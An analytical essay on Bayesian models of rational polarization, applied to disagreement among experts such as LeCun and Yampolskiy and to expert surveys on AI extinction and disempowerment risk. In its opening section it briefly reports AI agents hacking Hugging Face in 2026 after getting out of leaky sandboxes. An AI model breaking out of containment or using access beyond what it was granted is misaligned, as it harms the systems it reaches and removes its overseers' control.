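# Rational polarization and the split among experts on AI risk

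## Bayesian updating and the kinds of polarization

Research on rational polarization, in philosophy, psychology and economics, starts from the familiar fact that two people can look at the same evidence and end up no closer to agreement, or even further apart. Philosophers and psychologists have built models in which both people follow the rules of probability perfectly and still fail to agree, though most observers attribute such disagreement to bias in at least one of them. It is an open question how much real disagreement these models explain.

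The dispute over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity is a hard case for Bayesian accounts of polarization. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, put the probability below 0.01% in 2024, less than the chance of an asteroid doing it, according to TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, works on AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives Yampolskiy's estimate as 99%, and IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns* (2026) gives it as 99.9% for the next hundred years.

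LeCun and Yampolskiy draw opposite lessons from AI failures. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports LeCun's view that in such incidents the agents did what people had asked, the "sandboxes" meant to contain them were leaky, and better design would have prevented the trouble. He is not worried "at all" about extinction. Yampolskiy had discussed smaller failures in a 2024 interview, published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, where he argued that no AI system so far had been safe even at its own level of capability. He compared lasting control of a superintelligence to a "perpetual safety machine", as impossible as perpetual motion.

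To judge whether both of them could be reasoning well, we need a standard of good reasoning from evidence. The most common standard is Bayesian, and Henderson (2026) uses it in *Polarization and Disagreement* to distinguish reasonable responses to evidence from biased ones.

### Credences, odds and likelihood ratios

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. The credence a person holds before some piece of evidence arrives is the prior, and the one held afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two. It is easiest to use in terms of odds, where a credence of 25% corresponds to odds of 1 to 3. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the rule is:

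P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

Here P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The left side is the posterior odds. The right side is the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A ratio of 3 triples the odds, a ratio of one third cuts them to a third, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

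Bayesian updating is often easier to work with in log-odds. The log-odds of a credence p is the logarithm of p/(1−p). Instead of multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio, we add the logarithm of that ratio to the old log-odds. A piece of evidence therefore moves everyone who agrees on its likelihood ratio by the same distance in log-odds, wherever they start.

In percentages this looks quite different. Suppose a sceptic has a credence of 1% that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, and a concerned colleague has a credence of 25%. They then learn something that both consider three times more probable if the catastrophe is coming. The sceptic's odds go from 1:99 to 3:99, which is a credence of about 3%. The colleague's odds go from 1:3 to 3:3, which is 50%. Both have become more worried, and the gap between them has grown from 24 percentage points to 47. In log-odds (with natural logarithms)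 the gap was 3.5 before and is 3.5 now. If more evidence of the same strength keeps coming, each piece independent of the others, the two continue like this:

| Pieces of evidence | Sceptic | Concerned colleague | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 25% | 24 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 2.9% | 50% | 47 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 8.3% | 75% | 67 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 21% | 90% | 69 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 45% | 96% | 51 | 3.5 |
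| 5 | 71% | 98.8% | 28 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 88% | 99.6% | 12 | 3.5 |

These people respond to the evidence in exactly the same way throughout. Yet an observer who stopped watching after three pieces would report that the evidence had driven their views apart, while one who waited for all six would report that it had brought them together.

Log-odds also show how far apart LeCun and Yampolskiy are. If we take their estimates of 0.01% and 99.9% at face value and assume they refer to the same event and time span, their odds differ by a factor of about ten million. Moving from LeCun's estimate to Yampolskiy's would take fifteen independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3 and all pointing the same way.

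### When two people must move the same way

Under Bayes' rule, evidence raises the odds of a hypothesis if it is more probable under the hypothesis than under its negation, and lowers them if it is less probable. So two people who agree on how probable the evidence is under each will always update in the same direction, whatever their priors, provided neither starts at exactly 0 or 1.

In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart state exactly when two Bayesians' credences move apart. The lower credence falls and the higher one rises if and only if the person with the lower credence has a likelihood ratio below 1 and the person with the higher credence has one above 1. So if two people move in opposite directions on the same evidence, they disagree about what it indicates, unless one of them has made a mistake.

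The restriction to two hypotheses matters because "AI causes a catastrophe" covers many different scenarios. The probability of a piece of evidence given "catastrophe" is an average over those scenarios, weighted by each person's own prior. Two people could therefore agree on the likelihoods for every detailed scenario and still have different likelihood ratios for "catastrophe" as a whole.

LeCun's account of the 2026 incidents fits this framework fairly well. If leaky sandboxes fully explain them, the incidents are about as probable in a world that is safe from AI as in one that is not, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Someone who reasons as Yampolskiy does would set the ratio well above 1. LeCun's estimate of the risk would then stay about the same, while the other person's would rise. The two disagree about the likelihoods, but their estimates do not move in opposite directions.

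### Four things that people call polarization

The word "polarization" covers several different things, and an explanation of one may be no explanation of another.

The weakest kind of polarization is persistent disagreement, a difference in credence that remains after much shared evidence, whether or not it grows. Two jurors who begin deliberating with credences of 30% and 80% and end a week later at 35% and 75% are in persistent disagreement, even though they have moved slightly closer.

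Two people's credences can also move in the same direction by different amounts. In the first rows of the table, the sceptic's and the concerned colleague's credences both rise, but one rises by many more percentage points. Much of what looks like a widening split could be of this kind. It doesn't require disagreement about the evidence, and the difference in movement may disappear when credence is measured on another scale.

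Belief polarization proper is a stronger kind, in which two people move in opposite directions, away from each other, on the same evidence. In Henderson's example, two detectives have a handwritten letter that both believe the culprit left at the scene. Alice thinks the cramped handwriting is more typical of suspect A, and Bob thinks it is more typical of suspect B. Suppose Alice starts with a credence of 60% that A is guilty and Bob with 40%, and each considers the handwriting three times as probable from the suspect they associate it with. Alice then goes up to 82% and Bob goes down to 18%. Their likelihood ratios are 3 and 1/3, which are on opposite sides of 1, as Nielsen and Stewart's condition requires.

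Bimodality, finally, means that the distribution of opinions in a population has two separate peaks at a given moment. It can arise without any of the other three. For example, a thousand people might all start with a credence of 10% and agree about every likelihood. Half of them read a report with a likelihood ratio of 9, which takes them to 50%. The other half read a different report with a likelihood ratio of 1/11, which takes them to 1%. The population now has two peaks, but there is no persistent disagreement, because the two halves have not yet seen the same evidence. There is also no unequal movement or belief polarization, because everyone who read the same report reacted to it in the same way. If the two halves swap reports, and the reports are independent given whether the hypothesis is true, everyone arrives at about 8% and the peaks merge.

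Even the number of peaks can depend on the scale. If a population's log-odds form a single bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2, the same opinions plotted as percentages form two peaks, near 2% and 98%.

Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of views, one that treats AI as a controllable tool and one that treats it as an uncontrollable agent. A survey taken at one time cannot show how these clusters formed. The experts may have diverged after seeing the same evidence or after reading different things, or they may have disagreed from the start.

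### The martingale property

So far the question has been how a credence changes once evidence is in. Bayesian reasoning also restricts what people can expect of their own credences beforehand. Under the martingale property, a present credence must equal the average of the credences one expects to hold later, with each weighted by how probable one thinks it is. The proof takes two lines. Let E range over all the things one might learn, exactly one of which will turn out to be the case:

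expected later credence = sum over E of P(E) × P(H | E)

= sum over E of P(H and E) = P(H)

Dorst's *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* uses the example of a coin that is either fair or has a 70% chance of landing heads. If you think the two equally likely, your credence in heads on the next toss is 60%. If you see heads, your credence that the coin is fair drops from 50% to 41.7%. If you see tails, it rises to 62.5%. The average is 0.6 × 41.7% + 0.4 × 62.5%, which is 50%. You know how each result would change your opinion, but on average you expect no change. This is sensible, because if you expected the evidence to make you more confident on average, you would have reason to be more confident already. Dorst objects to standard Bayesian models on the grounds that people's political opinions often do shift in ways they could have predicted.

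The property applies to what a person expects of their own credences, given what they now believe. They can still expect somebody else's credences to move in a particular direction. For example, the sceptic at 1% and the colleague at 25% might agree that the evidence they are waiting for has a probability of 60% if the catastrophe is coming and 20% if it is not. If it fails to appear, that counts mildly against catastrophe, with a likelihood ratio of one half. Averaging over both outcomes, the colleague expects the sceptic to rise from 1% to about 1.2%, and the sceptic expects the colleague to fall from 25% to about 21.6%. Each expects to stay put, on average, and expects the other to move part of the way towards them. The same holds for any two people who share their likelihoods but differ in their priors.

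### Two theorems that make lasting disagreement puzzling

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that extends this expectation to the long run. It concerns two people with different priors who receive the same endless stream of evidence, which eventually settles every question they have opinions about. The theorem also requires that neither person gives probability zero to anything the other considers possible, a condition called absolute continuity. Each of them then assigns probability 1 to their opinions merging, in the sense that the largest difference between their probabilities on any question shrinks towards zero. They do not have to agree on likelihood ratios at the start, so even two people who polarize on the early evidence should expect to agree in the end. If Anna rules out nothing that Ben thinks possible, but Ben rules out something that Anna thinks possible,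 Ben still expects their opinions to merge, while Anna may not.

QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates two people watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One starts out expecting 11% heads and the other 89%. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point. But across all questions about the coin's future, the largest difference between their probabilities is still 0.23, down from 0.99. Merging can be slow, and the theorem doesn't limit how long it takes.

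The guarantee does not ensure convergence for the coin in the simulation. It holds "with probability 1", which allows exceptions for outcomes of probability zero, and both observers give probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 65%, as they do to every other exact value. Their convergence on this coin follows from a different theorem. Nielsen and Stewart further object that rationality does not require absolute continuity, because when the space of possibilities is large enough, every prior has to give probability zero to something. Without absolute continuity, merging can fail even on endless shared evidence.

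For AI catastrophe, the conditions on the evidence are at least as hard to meet as the one on the priors. Unlike a coin, which people can toss 600 times, this century will happen only once, and people have to form their opinions before it is over.

Robert Aumann's theorem concerns a different situation, in which people share a prior but have seen different evidence. *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) proves that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if the two have not shown each other their evidence. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

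For example, take one reader from each of the two groups above, the first at 50% and the second at 1%. Suppose it is common knowledge that both started at 10%, follow Bayes' rule and read independent reports. When the second reader announces 1%, the first can infer that the other report had a likelihood ratio of 1/11 and update to 8%. The second can use the first's announcement in the same way and also reach 8%. The announcements convey all the relevant evidence, so the first reader cannot stay at 50% after learning that the second is at 1%.

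The general proof uses the same kind of averaging as the martingale property. Let M be the smallest set of possible situations that is commonly known to contain the true one. M splits completely into groups of situations that the first person cannot tell apart, and that person's posterior is p in every group. The prior probability of the event given M is an average of these posteriors, so it is also p. The same reasoning applied to the second person, whose posterior is q, shows that this probability is q, so p equals q.

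Taken at face value, Aumann's theorem makes ordinary expert disagreement look irrational. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, points to scientists who have argued with each other in person and in print for decades. They know one another's opinions as well as anyone could and still differ, yet it would be strange to call them all irrational. He identifies four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his statement of the theorem leaves out. It must be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that both update by conditionalization (setting their new credence to their old credence given the evidence), that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, and that they update only on truths. Lederman shows that weakening any one of these assumptions in a natural way allows people with the same prior to knowingly disagree.

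LeCun and Yampolskiy have both made their views public, so ignorance of each other's opinion probably doesn't explain their disagreement. The assumption that they share a prior looks much weaker. LeCun considers extinction by AI less likely than extinction by asteroid, while Yampolskiy thinks safe superintelligence is impossible in principle, and two people who disagree that much need not have started with the same prior.

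## Whether expert estimates of AI risk form two camps

LeCun and Yampolskiy are near opposite ends of the range of expert estimates. Any large group has such extremes, so the distance between the two is not evidence that experts divide into camps. Here, the concerned camp means people who put the probability of AI catastrophe this century high, often at 10% or more, and the sceptical camp means people who put it very low, often under 1%. These camps may be two real clusters or only the edges of one broad spread, and we need the whole distribution of answers to find out which.

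### What would show two peaks

The first step is to draw a histogram and look for two peaks, though its shape can change with the width of the bars. The dip test, which the statisticians J. A. Hartigan and P. M. Hartigan published in 1985, does not depend on bar width. It takes the share of people who answered at or below each value and compares this curve with the closest curve that a single-peaked distribution could produce. The "dip" is the largest vertical distance between the two curves. If it is larger than chance would explain, the answers probably have more than one peak.

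A third method fits one bell curve to the answers, then a mixture of two, and checks whether the mixture fits enough better to justify the extra parameters. A better fit doesn't necessarily mean there are two groups, because two bell curves often fit a single lopsided hump better than one does. Even a real mixture of two groups may have only one peak. Two equally large groups whose answers form bell curves with the same standard deviation produce two peaks only when their means are more than two standard deviations apart.

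Percentages can hide a second peak as well as create one. If g is the density of opinions in log-odds, then the density in percentages is

f(p) = g(log(p/(1−p))) / (p(1−p))

Converting a density from log-odds to probability divides it by p(1−p). This multiplies the density by about 100 at a credence of 1% but only by 4 at 50%, so low answers bunch up near zero. Suppose half of a population centres on 0.1% and the other half on 20%, and each half forms a bell curve in log-odds with a standard deviation of 1.2. Plotted in log-odds, the population has two clear peaks. In a histogram of percentages with bars ten points wide, the first five bars hold about 62%, 13%, 9%, 6% and 4% of the population, which looks like a single group of sceptics with a long tail.

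Log-odds is the better scale for studying how evidence could have split people, because a given likelihood ratio moves everyone the same distance on it. But survey answers are least reliable on that scale.

### One wide spread among AI researchers

The largest set of answers comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In the autumn of 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions of a question about extinction, which AI Impacts assigned at random. The basic version asked how likely progress in AI is to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause, and the last added a 100-year limit.

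| Version | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation (points) | Width of middle half (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 22.1 | 19 |
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 | 19 |
| Inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 26.2 | 29 |
| Inability to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 | 29 |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 | 19.9 |

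Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second version should draw lower answers than the first, but its median is twice as high. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but wording alone evidently changes the answers a good deal.

A mean three times the median indicates a strong skew, with many low answers and a long tail of high ones. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compares the 1,321 raw answers to the basic version with those of 241 language models, and reports that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Answers to another question in the same survey show no gap in the middle that would separate two camps. It asked how good or bad the long-run effects would be if machines could do every task better and more cheaply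 than people. About 42% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, less than a 5% chance. About 20% gave at least 5% but less than 10%, about 28% gave at least 10% but less than 25%, and about 10% gave 25% or more.

These brackets could still hide a sceptical camp, as the histogram in the example did. That depends on how many people in the lowest bracket mean 3% and how many mean one in a million, a difference that respondents who think in whole percentages cannot express. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says that many answers of 0% and 1% might stand for tiny fractions of a percent, and rightly adds that this would hardly affect the median or the mean. But it matters a great deal for the number of peaks. The log-odds of 0% is minus infinity, so an analyst has to choose where to plot such an answer. Kauk draws every answer of 0.1% or less at the bottom of a logarithmic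 axis, which is sensible for a figure, but the height of the pile depends on where the axis stops.

A preference for round numbers can also create peaks. Suppose 20% of a sample answers exactly 5% and another 15% answers exactly 10%, with few answers in between. A single-peaked distribution can contain one such spike but not two, so the smaller spike guarantees a dip of at least 7.5 percentage points, far more than chance would produce in a sample of more than a thousand people. The dip test would then indicate two peaks, even if rounding were the only cause. Anyone who runs the test on the 2023 answers, which are public, would first have to allow for rounding.

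The form of the question may matter even more. In an experiment discussed by both Grace and colleagues and AI Impacts, members of the public saw examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts doubts that researchers would shift so far. Among the researchers surveyed, those who had thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest, and someone who meant 0.0001% would be more likely to type 0 or 1 than 5. This is a reasonable defence of the 5% median, but it does much less to establish the sceptics' exact position, which depends on the choice between 0 and 1.

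Selective participation probably does not explain the median either. Only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had thought about it little or very little also had a median of 5%. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but its FAQ still lists the results as "coming soon", and Kauk's November 2026 comparison relies on the 2023 answers. The best large sample of AI researchers is therefore already three years old.

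### Communities that stand apart

The evidence for two camps is much stronger when we compare communities. From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included specialists in several risks and superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accuracy on short-range questions. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with the Institute, gives these median probabilities for a catastrophe caused by AI:

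| By the end of | 88 superforecasters | 30 AI experts | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.3 | 3.6 |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 9.9 | 1.8 |

The gap between the two groups' estimates widens in percentage points the further ahead they look, but narrows in log-odds. For extinction by 2100, which the tournament defined as a population below 5,000, the median estimates were 0.38% and 3%, a gap of 2.1 in log-odds.

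Two groups with different medians can overlap so much that their combined estimates form a single peak, and the groups in this tournament overlapped heavily. Excluding seven participants who put the probability of extinction by AI at exactly zero, the middle 90% of answers from superforecasters and specialists ran from about one in a million to 37%, a span of 13 units of log-odds. A bell curve that wide has a standard deviation of about 4, so two groups with that much internal spread would need medians some 8 units apart to form separate peaks. The actual gap is about a quarter of that. The calculation is rough because it treats both groups as equally large bell curves, but the gap is far below the threshold. If we know that someone is a superforecaster, we can shift our guess about their estimate in the right direction, but the range of likely answers is still very wide.

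The comparison between experts and superforecasters also doesn't isolate the effect of expertise. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that treats AI risk as a major cause, according to the tournament's report as quoted in a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Another comment gives drop-out rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject. Hadshar also reports that the AI experts who best predicted other participants' answers gave a median probability of 3% for a catastrophe by 2100, close to the superforecasters' figure, but there were only five of these experts.

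Leaders in AI safety form a more distinct community. In February 2026, 59 people who were due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people who work on risks to humanity's survival, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. Estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. By comparison, half of the AI researchers in the basic 2023 sample gave an estimate of 5% or lower.

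Answers at the summit were most often between 20% and 29%, with a second cluster at 50% and above. Nine people answered 70% or more. These clusters are not the two camps, because both belong to the concerned camp and the sceptics are absent. The second cluster is also small, and people sometimes answer 50% when they mean that they have no idea.

Self-selection can move a whole distribution in this way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered an adapted version of the basic AI Impacts question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% bracket, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The study attributes the difference partly to who chose to come, and partly to different wording, the passage of more than two years, and the use of brackets instead of free numbers. Brackets that wide would also hide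 any peaks inside them.

Sorting of this kind could separate communities even if nobody had ever changed their mind. People who think AI will probably destroy humanity have a strong reason to work on preventing it, and people who think the idea absurd have every reason to work on something else. If a study pools equal numbers of people from safety organizations and people with no such attachment, their estimates may well form two peaks because of how the study recruited, even though the population as a whole has only one. This caution applies even more strongly to the 2023 study in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people precisely because they disagreed.

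### Different catastrophes, different assumptions

Part of the separation may come from how people interpret the question. The most useful recent evidence comes from a monthly survey of 339 experts, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). In its ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, panellists estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe under two scenarios, using the same threshold of 10% of humanity dying within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert's probability by 2100 was 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress.

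The Institute's summary reports only medians for these forecasts, so it does not show how many peaks each distribution has. But the difference between the scenarios is 1.7 in log-odds, nearly as large as the gap between superforecasters and AI experts in 2022. Two people who agreed about the danger of every kind of AI could therefore give estimates about as far apart as those two groups did, just because one assumed slow progress and the other rapid progress without saying so.

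After the 2022 tournament, some participants estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply substitute for human labour, arrives by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%, which narrowed the gap in log-odds only from 2.2 to 1.8. The comparison is inexact because the follow-up used a slightly different definition of extinction, but most of the disagreement seems to have been about what such an AI would do rather than whether it would arrive by 2070.

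Experts usually give higher estimates of AI risk than superforecasters, but the order can reverse when the threshold for harm is lower. In the panel's ninth wave, the median expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts and defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm. These experts put the chance of such a catastrophe within five years above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. Someone could accept all these estimates and still belong to the sceptical camp on extinction.

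"Disempowerment" is harder to define than a death toll. One participant in the summit survey put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought such a future might not be bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. People with views like these can give high estimates when a survey combines extinction and disempowerment in one question, but they give low estimates when a survey asks about population collapse.

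Even experts who agree on a definition may interpret a request for a probability differently. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines a six-sided die of which we have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. Based on those faces, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one face in six certainly has a star, and up to four might have one, so someone asked about certainty could answer 1/6 and someone asked about plausibility 4/6. If people who have seen the same three faces interpret the question in these different ways, their answers will form separate peaks even though they agree about the die. Lohn suspects that imprecise terms account for some of the dispute over AI risk. Experts can also give the same number on very different evidence. One who says 25% may have substantial evidence on both sides, while another who says it may have almost none on either.

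The surveys support "two camps" as a description of communities. AI safety leaders give much higher estimates than AI researchers in general, and the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave higher estimates than the superforecasters. Among AI researchers as a whole, the surveys show only a wide, skewed spread with many people in the middle. There could also be a distinct peak of sceptics far below 1%, but answers in whole percentages cannot establish it. Field's two clusters do not settle the question, because they concern how experts picture AI rather than the probability they give to catastrophe.

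### Whether the camps are moving apart

A survey can show belief polarization only if it follows the same individuals. The AI Impacts survey asks the same questions in each round but doesn't track the same respondents. Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, its respondents' collective forecast for when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Their estimates of extinction risk, and the spread of those estimates, barely changed. This is evidence against a rapid widening in that year, but the 2022 figures rest on only about 150 answers per question, and a constant spread could hide many individual changes.

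The 2022 tournament did follow individuals, but only for a few months. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months of discussion neither group had materially moved the other. The disagreement persisted, with no sign that the groups were driving each other further apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later scored the participants on 38 short-term questions that events had settled. Those scores measure accuracy, not whether anyone's view of the long-run risk has since changed.

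The expert panel is better placed to detect a change. It began in the summer of 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the first repeat of an earlier question, in the eighth wave, but that question was about AI's overall effect on society by 2040. The ninth wave's catastrophe forecasts could serve as a baseline if the Institute asks for them again.

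With two rounds of answers, researchers could compare each person's change in log-odds with their starting point. If beliefs were polarizing, people who started high would tend to rise and people who started low would tend to fall. Random error would make this harder to detect, because someone whose first answer was too high by chance will probably give a lower one next time. The extremes would then seem to converge even if nobody's opinion had changed. Researchers would need at least two baseline answers per person to correct for this. No survey of AI risk has yet observed shared evidence driving experts apart, so there is more evidence to support a model of why they fail to converge than a model of why they diverge.

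## How different background beliefs turn the same evidence in opposite directions

When two Bayesians move apart on the same evidence, their likelihood ratios lie on opposite sides of 1. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) argue that this can happen without bias, contrary to what many psychologists had assumed. Two people can agree on how probable the evidence is in every detailed scenario and still draw opposite conclusions if they differ on another question that affects what the evidence means.

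Their simplest example is an unfinished game of chess between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob look at the board and agree that White is ahead. Alice thinks Smith is playing White, so she concludes that Smith is the stronger player. Bob thinks Smith is playing Black, so he concludes that Jones is stronger. Alice's and Bob's beliefs about who is playing White are auxiliary beliefs, which are background beliefs that are not themselves in dispute but determine which conclusion a piece of evidence supports.

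### Which networks allow people to move apart

Jern and colleagues use Bayesian networks to work out when this can happen. A Bayesian network is a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows that show which variables depend directly on which others. Each node has a table of probabilities for its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. A node with no incoming arrows is a root, and its table is a prior. The smallest useful network has one arrow, from a hypothesis H to the evidence E.

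The two people in the analysis accept the same network diagram and conditional probability tables, and may differ only in their priors for the root variables. In the smallest network, they therefore share a likelihood ratio, so the evidence cannot move their credences in opposite directions. This rules out both divergence and the kind of convergence in which the higher credence falls and the lower one rises, which psychologists had often treated as the rational response to mixed evidence.

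Jern and colleagues then add a third variable, V, and consider the seven networks that connect all three variables and in which nothing depends on E. In four of these networks, every path from a root to the evidence passes through H. V might be a cause of H, for example, or an intermediate step between H and E. Once we know whether H is true, people's priors make no difference to how probable the evidence is, so everyone again has the same likelihood ratio and only parallel movement is possible.

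In the other three networks, some path from a root reaches the evidence without passing through H. V may be a second cause of E, as in the chess game. It may influence both H and E while H also influences E, or it may be a common cause of H and E with no arrow between them. In these networks, people may move in parallel, converge or diverge, depending on the probabilities. Any of the seven networks that allows convergence also allows divergence, so anyone who accepts either convergence or divergence as rational has no general reason to reject the other. The common-cause network needs a V with at least three values, because Jern, Chang and Kemp showed in *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (2009) that two are not enough.

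The third variable matters because a likelihood is an average over its values, just as the likelihood for "catastrophe" was an average over scenarios. If V is either true or false, then

P(E | H) = P(V | H) × P(E | H, V) + P(not-V | H) × P(E | H, not-V)

Only the weights, P(V | H) and P(not-V | H), need to differ between the two people.

Jern and colleagues tested whether polarization requires carefully chosen numbers. In each of several simulations, they filled in the tables at random 20,000 times and gave two simulated people random priors. The two people's beliefs moved apart in 5% to 12% of cases. The count included changes as small as a thousandth of a percentage point, so it is evidence that polarization doesn't require carefully chosen numbers, but not that it is usually large.

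### A worked example about AI

Suppose that H is "advanced AI will be hard to control" and A is "fixes to visible faults carry over to stronger systems". The evidence E is that a model misbehaved and its developers fixed the fault. H and A are independent, and both are causes of E. Two people accept the following probabilities for E:

| | H true (hard to control) | H false (not hard to control) |
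|---|---|---|
| A true (fixes carry over) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| A false (fixes do not carry over) | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The numbers are invented, but each has a possible explanation. If fixes carry over and control isn't hard, engineers will keep finding and repairing faults, as they do with most new technology. If fixes carry over but control is hard, the difficulty probably comes from faults that nobody can repair, so successful repairs are less common. If fixes don't carry over and control is hard, each new system misbehaves in a new way and gets a new patch. If fixes don't carry over but control is easy, the systems were probably well behaved to begin with, so there is little to repair.

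A sceptic has a credence of 10% in H and 90% in A. For the sceptic,

P(E | H) = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24

P(E | not-H) = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56

The likelihood ratio is 0.24/0.56, or 3/7. This lowers the sceptic's odds on H from 1:9 to 1:21, and their credence from 10% to about 4.5%.

A concerned person has a credence of 40% in H and 10% in A. For this person,

P(E | H) = 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.56

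P(E | not-H) = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24

The likelihood ratio is now 7/3, so the odds go from 2:3 to 14:9 and the credence rises from 40% to about 61%. Both people apply Bayes' rule correctly, but the sceptic takes the repaired fault as a sign that engineering works, while the concerned person takes it as one more patch on a system that will need others.

These people's views can also converge under the same network. If they check a model and do not find a fault that its developers fixed, the sceptic's credence in H rises to 16% and the concerned person's falls to 28%. Their views also converge if we swap their auxiliary beliefs. On seeing E, someone at 40% on H who thinks that fixes carry over falls to 22%, while someone at 10% who thinks that fixes don't carry over rises to 21%.

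So a whole population will polarize only if people's views on H and A tend to go together, with most sceptics trusting that fixes will work and most concerned people doubting it. This pattern need not be a coincidence. *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* (Benoît and Dubra, 2016) points out that earlier evidence of the same kind would already have sorted people this way.

The example also depends on A reversing the direction of the evidence. The difference between the two likelihoods is

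P(E | H) − P(E | not-H) = 0.4 × (1 − 2 × P(A))

which is positive for anyone with a credence in A below 50% and negative for anyone above it. If A affected only the strength of the evidence, so that a repaired fault meant a great deal when A was false and nothing when A was true, no two people could move in opposite directions. LeCun's account of the 2026 incidents, with its likelihood ratio near 1, seems closer to this weaker case. For actual polarization, sceptics would have to find such incidents reassuring.

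People sometimes find a contained accident reassuring. In a 1991 experiment by the psychologist Plous, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same description of a breakdown that had ended safely, and each side became more convinced of its own view. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may have expected even safe plants to have breakdowns and contain them, while opponents may have taken any breakdown as a sign of danger. Plous's results do not show whether the participants reasoned this way.

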